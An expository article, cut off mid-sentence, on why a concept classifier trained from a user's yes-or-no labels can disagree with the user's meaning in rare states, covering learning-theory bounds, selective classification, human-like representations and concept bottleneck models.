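# When a person's word and an agent's learned concept disagree on rare states

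## What it means for a word and a learned concept to disagree

People can instruct software agents and robots in ordinary words. Some of these words, such as "storage area" or "healthy food", name a property that a situation either has or lacks. One way to teach an agent such a word is to ask a person whether it applies to each of a set of situations, then train a model on the yes-or-no answers. The model will usually agree with the person on situations much like the ones they judged, but it may not on others. When they disagree, an agent that relies on the model may do something its user ruled out or avoid something the user never minded.

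Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, built a small game that contains all the parts of the problem. An agent on a seven-by-seven grid has to bring a ladder to a target. It can craft a ladder from planks it picks up, or it can enter a storage area, take a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants the agent to deliver the ladder without entering the storage area, but the game awards extra points for picking up the broken ladder, so the highest-scoring strategy is to go in.

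A *state* is one situation the agent can be in, as its inputs represent it. Here, each state is a small colour image of the grid. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually learned, for choosing an action in each state. A *concept* is a yes-or-no property of a situation that a person names with a word or phrase, such as being in the storage area. A *label* is the user's yes or no for one state, and a *label query* is the request for it. The system in this experiment, PRESCA, uses a few hundred labels to train a *concept classifier*, a model that takes any state and outputs whether the concept applies. The classifier provides the word's *grounding*, the link between "storage area" and the states it should refer to. The agent then trains again, losing points in every state where the classifier outputs yes.

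### Why designers want agents that take words

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that agents should accept advice and give explanations in terms their users already understand, however the agents reason internally. Without a shared vocabulary, people would have to learn to read the agent's internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images and recorded movements. They think exchanging raw data would put an intolerable mental load on the person.

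The older alternatives also have drawbacks. A designer can write a reward function, a numerical score that the agent learns to maximise. Soni and colleagues point out that lay users will struggle to find numbers that produce the behaviour they want, and that the task gets harder when states are images. A rule that deducts points inside the storage area needs some test for being inside, so the designer still needs the missing concept. In another method, the user picks the better of two behaviours, over many pairs, and the system fits a reward function to the choices. This suits tasks whose standards people cannot put into words. Kambhampati and colleagues call it "wildly cumbersome" for a preference that takes one sentence to state, and the user has to judge the agent's whole performance even when the preference concerns only one room.

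Demonstrations have a similar weakness. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that carries coffee past a laptop. A demonstrated path shows the detour but not the reason for it, while the sentence "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names the object that matters. Even then, the system uses a language model to decide whether to widen "laptop" to all electronic devices, and the result may not match what the user meant. Kambhampati and colleagues likewise ask only for groundings that approximate the user's own. They describe any learned grounding as "noisy at best" and conclude that methods relying on one must tolerate its errors or go back to the user.

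### The divergence set

Write c(s) for the user's meaning: c(s) = 1 if the user would say that the concept applies in state s, and c(s) = 0 if they would say that it does not. Write ĉ(s) for the classifier's output in the same state. The *divergence set* contains the states where the two differ:

D = { s : ĉ(s) ≠ c(s) }

The user's word c and the agent's learned concept ĉ can disagree in two ways, with different consequences. Where c(s) = 1 and ĉ(s) = 0, the agent receives no penalty for being in a place its user forbade. Where c(s) = 0 and ĉ(s) = 1, the agent is penalized for being in a harmless place, so it may take a longer route or fail at its task.

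The harm from disagreement depends on how often the agent enters the divergence set D. Let P be the *labelling distribution*, from which the labelled states were drawn, and let d be the *visited distribution*, the states the agent meets when it follows its policy. Classifiers are usually tested on labelled states held back from training, and the error on those states estimates P(D), the probability that a state drawn from the labelling distribution lies in D. The user has more reason to care about d(D), the same probability under the visited distribution. A classifier could be wrong on one labelled state in a thousand but on half the states along the agent's route, if that route runs through D. Overall accuracy is also a weak measure when the concept seldom applies, as Soni and colleagues assume. If the storage area took up two of the 49 cells, a classifier that always output no would be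 right on about 96% of the cells but useless for the user's purpose.

The function c belongs to one user. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed on only about half the questions. The researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning, and their participants overestimated how many others would agree with them. Similarity is a looser question than membership, so these figures probably exaggerate how often two people would disagree about a yes-or-no concept. On membership itself, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, cite an earlier experiment by McCloskey and Glucksberg in which 17% of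 answers about categories such as fish and sports differed from the majority's. That much disagreement still matters for a classifier trained on strangers' labels. Kambhampati and colleagues consider crowd-sourced labels sufficient for everyday words, but that seems too generous when an agent acts for one particular person.

The user may also have no verdict on some states. In those states, c(s) has no value, and it makes little sense to call the classifier right or wrong.

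*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) uses a broader notion, conceptual misalignment, defined as a difference between two collaborators' interpretations of a task, even when they use the same words. For example, a person who asks for a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old" may have less text and bolder shapes in mind, while the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. Two interpretations can differ in this way and still give the same yes or no in every state an agent meets, whereas the divergence set counts only differences that change the answer.

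### Three senses of "rare state"

These disagreements concentrate in states that researchers call "rare", a word that covers three separate properties. A state may be *improbable in the labelled data*, so the classifier had few or no examples like it. It may be *unvisited in training*, so the agent never acted there while learning its policy. Or it may be *borderline in meaning*, so the user hesitates or would answer differently on another day.

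A household robot shows how the three can differ. Suppose its user says "keep out of the storage area" and labels photographs of the house, nearly all taken by day, while the robot practises mostly at night with the cellar door locked.

| State | Common in the labelled data? | Visited in training? | Clear to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storeroom with the lights off | No | Yes | Yes |
| The cellar, full of boxes, in daylight | Yes | No | Yes |
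| An alcove in the hall where parcels pile up | Yes | Yes | No |

A few more photographs would probably fix the classifier's mistake in the dark storeroom. The classifier may well be right about the cellar already, but it is unclear what the policy does there, where the robot has never acted. More photographs of the alcove will not help until the user decides what the alcove is.

In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) distinguish truly ambiguous inputs from those that the training data underrepresent. They call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being its correct label, whatever any particular model outputs. Using images of handwritten digits and clothing, they compared 16 methods for flagging inputs that a classifier is likely to get wrong. The methods that were best at catching ambiguous images did worse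 on corrupted, adversarial and invalid ones, and the reverse also held. A designer who tests a warning system only on unfamiliar inputs therefore learns little about how it handles ambiguous ones.

A classifier's uncertainty is a poor substitute for the user's. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 digit images, out of 10,000, on which an ordinary classifier was least certain, and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. The rest were malformed, or were clear digits that the model was unsure how to classify. In their results, ambiguous images tend to lie near a good classifier's boundary, but most images near the boundary are not ambiguous. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Agile Deliberation* for models that classify images from a written definition. Such a model may be confident about an image that people find ambiguous, such as a salad with creamy dressing when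 the concept is "healthy food".

### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose the user tells the agent to stay out of the storage area and later finds it there. Any of four faults could have caused this, and they need different remedies.

**The labels left several concepts possible.** In the ladder game, the broken ladder lies on a green patch that marks the storage area. If every state the user marked yes shows the agent on the patch with the ladder beside it, then "on the green patch" and "close to a broken ladder" fit the labels equally well. If the user meant the patch, a classifier that learned to detect the ladder will fail once the ladder is moved. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that had learned to label pictures "wolf" based on snow in the background. It connects such errors to an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A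 linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit, but no behaviour the linguist can observe will settle whether the word means a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached part of one. Practical cases are usually easier to settle, since a wolf on grass or a green patch without a ladder would fit one candidate concept and not the other. People often choose the intended concept without seeing such a case. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to common-sense expectations about physical causes and human behaviour, whereas statistical models typically follow correlations in their data.

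**The agent's input leaves out something the user sees.** *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving agent trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, a situation with an ambulance and one without it look identical to the agent, although it should pull over in the first and keep driving in the second. More training in the simulator cannot teach it the difference. A concept classifier has the same limit: if two situations produce the same input and the user answers yes to one and no to the other, the classifier must be wrong about one of them. In that case c is no longer a function of the agent's state, and the remedy is a richer input that distinguishes the two situations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's action there is unacceptable in at least one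 real situation that maps to it. One unacceptable action therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but a long run of acceptable ones does not prove that it isn't, because the bad situation may not have come up yet.

**The user's meaning is unsettled, or has changed.** Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 students whether each of 132 items belonged to a category, for example whether chess is a sport, and asked again about a month later. On average, the students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as fish, and 19% for improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight items drew fully consistent answers, and all eight were clear members, such as trout and hammer. The researchers chose mostly borderline items, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday cases. Some students seemed to have moved a threshold, such as how much effort an activity needs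 to count as a sport, while others seemed to have switched criteria, for example from physical effort to competition. For a classifier, the first kind of change shifts a boundary that may already be roughly right, and the second can reverse answers in many unrelated states. A user may also settle the meaning only while labelling, which is known as concept evolution. In either case, a classifier can match every label it received and still disagree with what its user now means.

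**The concept is represented correctly but does not determine the action.** The divergence set may be empty, and the agent still enters states that the word covers. The ladder game awards two points for picking up the broken ladder and, after retraining, deducts two for every state in which the classifier outputs yes. If the deduction had been half a point, an agent that passed through three such states would have lost 1.5 points and gained two, so even a perfect classifier would not have kept it out.

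Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested robot policies that take spoken-style instructions. They left a scene unchanged and altered the instruction to name a different object within reach. Across four policies in simulation, the robot went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet simple models fitted to the policies' internal activations could recover which object the new instruction had named, so the word had reached the policies' internals. This does not show that the policies had linked the word to the right object in view. Jiang and colleagues found that attention for the object's name could stay fixed on the original object, so the failure may be partly one of grounding.

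Language models that act in text have shown a related gap between their reasoning and their actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), models of up to 27 billion parameters chose repeatedly among buttons with unknown rewards. Their written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they pressed the button that had given the best rewards so far. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls this kind of conflict between a robot's stated plan and its behaviour "reasoning-action misalignment". More labels for the concept would not help such an agent, because its error comes after the classification.

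## What a small set of labels can and cannot settle

In the ladder game, "on the green patch" and "close to a broken ladder" could both fit every label the user gave, and so could other concepts. Suppose we simplify the game so that a state is just the agent's position, one of 49 cells, and the user has labelled 40 of them. Each of the other nine could be a yes or a no, so 2⁹ = 512 concepts agree with all 40 labels. In any one of those nine cells, half of these concepts apply and half do not, so the labels alone give no reason to expect either answer.

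### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with an invented word, *grue*. An object is grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for an emerald that nobody examines until after t. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman (1983) concluded that because regularities can be found anywhere, it is pointless to call a prediction valid for following a past regularity unless one can say which regularities count.

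Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before t, and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker the definition of green would mention a time. Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used the words, since "green", unlike "grue", has a long record in successful predictions.

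Goodman's grue problem also applies to a concept classifier, with "labelled by the user" in place of "examined before t". A classifier could learn a concept that matches "storage area" in every labelled state and reverses it everywhere else, and it would fit the labels perfectly while being wrong in every unlabelled state. Nobody expects training to produce this classifier, because every training method has an *inductive bias* that favours some classifiers over others that fit equally well. But that bias does not come from the labels. Ilievski and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all statistical learners without prior knowledge generalise equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Success on unlabelled states therefore depends on how well the bias fits the way the user applies the word. For Goodman, the record of how people have used the words separates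 green from grue, and a model trained from scratch on images and yes-or-no answers has no access to that record.

Examining one emerald after t would settle the matter, and so would one label for the green patch without its ladder. But a random set of labels may well include no such state.

### The chance of missing a region

Let R be the region of states where two candidate concepts differ, and let p be its probability under the labelling distribution. A randomly drawn state misses R with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

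| Probability of the region, p | Chance that 300 labels all miss it | Labels needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |

The ladder experiment used about three hundred labels. That is enough to find a region that makes up a hundredth of the labelling distribution, but probably not one that makes up a thousandth.

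Even these figures somewhat understate the number of labels needed. A flexible classifier may fit one unusual label without extending the answer to nearby states, and a 95% chance of getting at least two labels in the one-in-a-thousand region takes about 4,740 labels. If there are ten such regions, 2,995 labels have only about a 60% chance of reaching all of them. The formula also assumes independent draws. Three hundred frames from a single walk through a house are mostly near-copies of one another, so they include far fewer distinct states than 300 independent draws would.

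However, the calculation applies only to states drawn at random. A user who suspects that the classifier has confused the patch with the ladder can move the ladder and label one state.

### What a guarantee of low average error covers

Learning theory does offer a guarantee for small sets of labels. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce. Assume that one of them matches the user's meaning exactly and that the user makes no mistakes. Call a classifier *consistent* if it agrees with every label. If the number of labels satisfies

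n ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent classifier in H has an error rate of at most ε.

The proof reuses the probability that random labels all miss a region. If a classifier's error rate is above ε, its divergence set has probability above ε, so n random labels all miss that set with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). H contains at most |H| such classifiers, so the chance that any of them is consistent with all n labels is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the bound.

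Suppose H contains 2²⁰ classifiers, about a million, and the user wants 95% confidence that the error is at most 1%. Then ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and the formula gives (13.86 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 1,686 labels. Doubling the size of H adds only about 70 labels, but lowering the maximum error to 0.1% multiplies the number of labels required by ten.

With 300 labels, the same formula guarantees only that the error is below 5.6%. If two of the 49 cells are storage, a useless classifier that always outputs no has an error of 4%, which is already below that limit. For infinite families of classifiers, theorists replace ln|H| with a term based on the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) quotes a version that guarantees an error of at most 36% for a family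 of VC dimension 10 with 300 labels. Trained classifiers may have much lower error than these limits, but something other than the number of labels would then explain the difference.

The guarantee also applies only to the average error. A 1% error could come from isolated mistakes all over the house or from one room that the classifier always gets wrong, and the bound is the same in both cases.

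### When the agent visits different states

Ilievski and colleagues point out that the main mathematical theories of generalisation assume that new data resemble the training data. When the new data differ, there are no guarantees in general. The states an agent encounters usually do differ from its training data, because they depend on its policy.

A classifier with an average error of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% target above, can still be wrong on half of the states the agent visits. This happens if the errors fill one region with probability 0.001 under the labelling distribution and the agent's task puts half of its visits in that region. The states there look the same as they did under the labelling distribution, but the agent encounters them more often.

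More generally, if no state is more than w times as probable under the visited distribution d as under the labelling distribution P, then d(D) ≤ w · P(D). In the example, w is 0.5/0.001 = 500. To guarantee an error of at most 1% along the agent's route, the error under P would have to be at most 0.002%, which takes about 843,000 labels by the formula for a million classifiers. If the agent reaches states that have zero probability under P, no number of labels is enough.

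*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) studies changes in which the same groups of inputs appear in new proportions. It also explains why testing on held-back labels does not help. Two classifiers with almost no error on data like the training data must give almost the same answers there, so more data of that kind cannot show which is better. In one set of chest X-rays the paper mentions, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place as treatment. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

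One remedy is to draw the labelled states from the agent's own visits. In the example, about 1,686 labels would then guarantee an error of at most 1% on the route. But this guarantee holds only while the policy stays the same, and people usually teach an agent a concept to change its policy. The ladder agent trains again once it has the classifier, and then visits different states.

### Abstaining where consistent classifiers disagree

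A classifier can also decline to answer in some states, leaving the agent to ask the user or stay away. The *version space* is the set of all classifiers in H that are consistent with the labels, and the *disagreement region* is the set of states where at least two of them give different answers. If H contains the user's meaning and the labels are correct, the version space also contains the user's meaning. A consistent classifier can then be wrong only in the disagreement region, because everywhere else it gives the same answer as the user's meaning.

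El-Yaniv and Wiener use this to build a *selective classifier*, one that may abstain. It answers where all the consistent classifiers agree and abstains otherwise, so under these assumptions it never makes a mistake. They also prove that no method that avoids all mistakes can answer more often. If another method answered in a state where two consistent classifiers differ, it could be wrong, because either classifier could match the user's meaning.

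This result holds for each state separately, so, unlike the bound on average error, it still holds when the distribution changes. The drawback is reduced *coverage*, the probability that the classifier gives an answer. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the best possible coverage without mistakes as 1 minus the probability of the disagreement region. That probability depends on where the agent goes. Coverage of 99.9% under the labelling distribution could still mean an interruption in every second state on the agent's route.

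Coverage can be poor for concepts that seldom apply. Suppose the user's storage area is a single cell among the 49, and the user has answered no in 30 different cells. A single yes would have identified the storage area, but each no eliminates only one candidate, so 19 remain. Any classifier that picks one of the 19 is wrong in at most two cells, the one it picked and the true one. A classifier that must never be wrong has to abstain in all 19, even though the correct answer is no in 18 of them.

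El-Yaniv and Wiener used a family of this kind to show how expensive certainty can be. With S as the set of possible states, their method has a coverage of at least

1 − (1/n)(ln 2 · min(|H|, |S|) + ln(1/δ))

with probability 1 − δ. The bound on average error contains the logarithm of |H|, whereas this one contains |H| itself, or the number of states if that is smaller. For the 49-cell game, 300 labels guarantee a coverage of about 88%. For a million classifiers and at least as many states, a guaranteed coverage of 99% takes about 73 million labels, where 1,686 were enough for an average error of 1%. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

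If H is infinite, coverage can be zero however many labels the user provides. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the yes states on one arc and the no states on another, bulging towards each other, and let H contain every straight boundary. Between any two labelled states on an arc, the curve sticks out towards the opposite arc, so some boundary consistent with the labels cuts off the states in between. Every unlabelled state is therefore in dispute. This result depends on how the states are arranged, and the same method has useful guaranteed coverage when they come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The method is also easy to run with straight boundaries. It adds the new state to the labels first as a yes and then as a no, and abstains if a straight boundary can separate the examples both times.

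The assumption of perfect labels is a bigger problem in practice. If a user gets 1% of answers wrong, a set of 300 labels has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. One mistake is enough to remove the user's true meaning from the version space, and then unanimity among the remaining concepts no longer proves that their answer is correct. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) describes a method that is more tolerant of mistakes. It takes one reasonably accurate classifier and learns from its errors where to abstain. This method answers more often, but without certainty.

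Designers of neural networks typically make the same exchange by computing a confidence score and letting the network answer only when the score is high enough. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets the threshold to keep the error rate on answered inputs below a chosen limit, but measures both error and coverage under one fixed distribution. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between a real classifier and one that abstains ideally into label noise, approximation error, and *ranking error*, which occurs when the score puts wrong answers above right ones. Ranking error is the main worry in a rare region. A network that confidently mistakes a dark storeroom for a corridor will answer, and if no labelled example comes from a dark room, its designers have no data that would reveal the mistake.

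### The reply from human-like representations

These bounds are worst-case because they must hold for every concept in H, including ones as strange as grue, which people do not use. Quine connected grue to similarity. Two green emeralds seem alike to us, but a green one and a blue one do not, even if both are grue. A model pretrained on large amounts of images or text might absorb some of that sense of similarity. In its *representation*, the internal numbers it computes for each input, situations that people find alike would lie close together. An agent using that representation could then learn much of a person's concept from a few labels.

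*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives this idea a mathematical form. A teacher describes a new object to a student through comparisons, such as whether it is closer to a dog than to a fish. The student interprets each comparison in its own representation, which reverses some fraction ε of the answers. In the paper's formula, the number of comparisons the student needs is proportional to 1/(1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. If 10% of the answers are reversed, the student needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons as a perfectly matched one, and at 30% it needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50% the answers carry no information. Above 50%, the number needed falls again, because the student can flip the answers back if most are known to be reversed. The theory therefore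 predicts that moderately aligned models will learn worst.

The researchers tested the prediction on 491 image models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The models closest to human judgement did learn best from a few examples, and the least aligned beat those in the middle. The same order held on a set of natural photographs chosen because most models misclassify them. The five most aligned models scored between 45% and 60% on these photographs, depending on the measure of alignment, while the middle five scored between 10% and 18%. Even the most aligned group therefore got at least 40% of the photographs wrong.

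Better models might differ in many ways besides alignment, so an experiment that changes alignment directly is stronger evidence. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three images, then used its judgements to adjust other image models. One model had placed lizards near plants because of their colour and texture, and the adjustment moved them towards other animals. Learning from one example per class improved in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy also rose on every test of unfamiliar subgroups, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that most models misclassify. These gains are directly relevant to states that are improbable in the labelled data, which makes the reply hard to dismiss.

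How much a few labels can settle depends on which similarities the model gets right. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) analyses a learner that scores a new case by its similarity to labelled ones. The simplest setting has two labelled cases with scores y₀ and y₁. The prediction for the new case is a(y₀ + y₁)/(1 + b), where a is its similarity to each labelled case and b is the similarity between those two. Suppose both labelled cases are storerooms scored 1, the new state is a dark storeroom, and a score above 0.5 counts as yes. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the prediction is 0.8, so the answer is yes. If the model underrates the dark room's similarity to the others, using a = 0.2, the prediction falls to 0.27 and the answer becomes no. An equally large error in the similarity between the two labelled rooms, with b =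 0.9, gives 0.63 and leaves the original answer unchanged. Similarity errors therefore do the most damage when they involve the unlabelled state, and nobody has checked the model's similarities there.

In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, agents with more human-like representations did better on actions they had not tried and, while learning, took fewer actions that people judged harmful. The researchers still call this kind of alignment helpful but not sufficient.

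Other results make it risky to assume that alignment on ordinary cases carries over to unusual ones. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that alignment predicted only about 20% of the variation in learning from one example, even on images similar to those used to measure alignment. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits. A human-like grasp of words also doesn't ensure a human-like grasp of images. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that language models can match human conceptual structure closely, especially after training to follow instructions. But an agent that sees its surroundings also has to connect those words to images. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) compared 37 models that differed only in the component that processes images.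 Models tended to do worse on tests of common failures when their image and language components matched less well, so a poor connection between the two can cancel the benefit of representing the word well.

Borderline states raise a different problem, because the similarity judgements come from groups. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that a group's average may not represent any individual in it. A model aligned with that average can predict what most people would call the alcove full of parcels, but this user may disagree with them. Alignment might still help the agent notice that it should ask. After the adjustment by Muttenthaler and colleagues, correlations between the models' uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from below 0.2 to near 0.5 on broad comparisons.

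Human-like representations also do little to separate concepts that are all natural to people. "On the green patch" and "close to a broken ladder" are both ordinary ideas, as are a collapsed lung and the drain that treats it. If pretraining cuts the candidates from a million to 20, the labels needed for an average error of 1% fall from 1,686 to about 600. But if the last two candidates differ only in a region of probability 0.001, it still takes 2,995 random labels to have a 95% chance of including one from that region. Without such a label, the classifier will get the region right only if its bias happens to favour the concept the user had in mind.

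## Experiments on concept bottleneck models

Learning theory does not determine which of two natural concepts a trained classifier will detect when both fit the labels. Many of the relevant experiments use *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a set of named concepts from the input and then make a decision from those predictions. People can read and correct the predicted concepts while the model is in use.

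### The architecture and its training

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write a concept bottleneck model as f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns the input x into one value for each named concept, and the label predictor f turns those values into the final answer. The researchers tested the model on two tasks. In the first, it grades the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten concepts that include bone spurs and joint narrowing. In the second, it identifies which of 200 species a photographed bird belongs to, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as having black wings. Every training example is labeled with both the concepts and the answer.

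Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- *Independent* training fits g to the true concept labels, and separately fits f to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- *Sequential* training fits g in the same way, but then fits f to g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- *Joint* training fits both at once, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

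Only joint training lets mistakes in the final answer change what g computes. If λ is small, g can depart from the labelled concepts when doing so improves the final answer.

An ordinary network without concepts named the wrong species for 17.5% of the birds. The joint bottleneck was wrong for 19.9%, and the other two for about 24%. All three bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network on the x-rays. The bird models got only about 3% of the concepts wrong, which Koh and colleagues took as a sign that the predicted concepts matched the intended ones. They caution in a footnote that the test data may be skewed, so that a model that has learned spurious correlations still scores well on concepts.

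### What a concept score can carry

The concept predictor usually gives f a score rather than a yes or no. *Leakage* is any information in that score beyond whether the concept applies.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested for it with images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A model given only those values could do no better than guessing, at 50%. They trained g without the odd-or-even labels, froze it, and trained f on its scores. The model classified 69% of the images correctly.

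Classifier scores carry extra information because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. A nine, for example, may lie closer to "four" than a zero does. The scores therefore describe the whole image to some extent, even if nobody trained the classifiers to help with the task.

Joint training rewards concept scores that carry extra information about the answer. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. They measured AUC, the probability that a random yes example scores higher than a random no example. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, while a jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept,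 with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would be chance.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) ran a similar check on the knee x-rays. They trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a model that received that concept's true value. The figures below are root mean square errors in the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3.

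| What f receives | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent bottleneck's predictions | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck's predictions | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck's predictions | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a single concept predicted the grade almost as well as all ten. The number labelled "bone spurs", for example, must have contained much of the x-ray's information about the grade.

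*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives formal definitions of leakage. Let I(A; B) be the mutual information between A and B, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the final answer. *Task leakage* means I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). *Inter-concept leakage* means Ĉ has more information about some other concept than C does. In the digit test, C never varies, so I(C; Y) = 0 and any success above chance is task leakage. In most real models, researchers can only estimate these quantities or use substitutes such as the tests above.

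Leakage is different from disagreement with the user. A classifier might output 0.9 for a full storeroom and 0.7 for a half-empty one, and count both as yes. The scores reveal how full the room is, but both verdicts match the user's meaning. To find the divergence set, researchers have to examine what makes a verdict change.

### What concept predictions rest on

For each concept, Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels in a bird photograph to which the model's prediction is most sensitive. The maps for wing pattern covered the entire bird, and those for leg colour missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. The evidence is weak because the researchers suspect that saliency methods suit these models poorly.

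Changing the image is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered parts of each bird with black patches. Covering the part that a concept describes changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model's prediction of the tail's colour stayed the same after the tail was covered. The difference was larger for photographs of everyday objects, at 0.144 against 0.095. Black patches are an unfamiliar input, but filling the covered area with an average colour gave similar results.

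Raman and colleagues think the model infers a tail's colour from the head and body. This inference is sensible when the tail is hidden, and it will be right for most birds. It fails for a bird with an unusual tail, even when the tail is clearly visible.

The same thing can happen to a concept that a user teaches. Suppose a household robot has a bottleneck with two concepts, "storage area" and "boxes in view", and its user labels 1,000 photographs of the house.

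| Photograph | Number | Storage area? | Boxes in view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom with boxes | 99 | Yes | Yes |
| Emptied storeroom | 1 | Yes | No |
| Bedroom on moving day | 1 | No | Yes |
| Other rooms | 899 | No | No |

A "storage area" classifier that actually detects boxes agrees with the user on 998 of the 1,000 photographs. Its expected accuracy on new photographs taken in the same way is also 99.8%. But it is wrong about every emptied storeroom, so once the user clears out the storeroom, the robot is free to enter it on every trip. A set of only 300 photographs chosen at random would have a 55% chance of missing both unusual kinds.

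More concepts can make this easier, because each may supply a clue about the others. Raman and colleagues consider s clues, each present in at least a fraction β of the images and correct about the concept with probability at least 1 − α. Their theorem gives a predictor that uses only the clues and has an error of at most α + (1 − β)ˢ. With ten clues that are each present half the time and 99% reliable, the bound is about 1.1%. The second term is the probability that all the clues are missing if they occur independently. The attributes of real birds do not occur independently, so the figure is only a rough guide.

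A network's concept scores can depend on irrelevant parts of an image even when the concepts are uncorrelated in the data. Raman and colleagues made images in which each position held a square or a triangle, independently of the others. All their networks learned the concepts perfectly. The researchers then searched for the most damaging changes outside the position relevant to each concept. These changes, which will seldom occur in ordinary images, moved the concept scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

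Training on more combinations of concepts made the concept scores more consistent under ordinary variation. For each concept, Raman and colleagues measured how far the score could differ between two images with the same true value. With half of the available combinations in training, this difference fell to 0.06 for the artificial shapes and 0.14 for the photographs.

### Correcting concepts while the model is in use

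In an *intervention*, a person replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one, and the label predictor f recalculates the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true concept values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best once all ten were correct, because its f had learned from true values. In a joint model with a very small λ, replacing the predictions with the true values slightly increased the error.

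So correct concepts do not guarantee a correct decision. Suppose the robot's f computes

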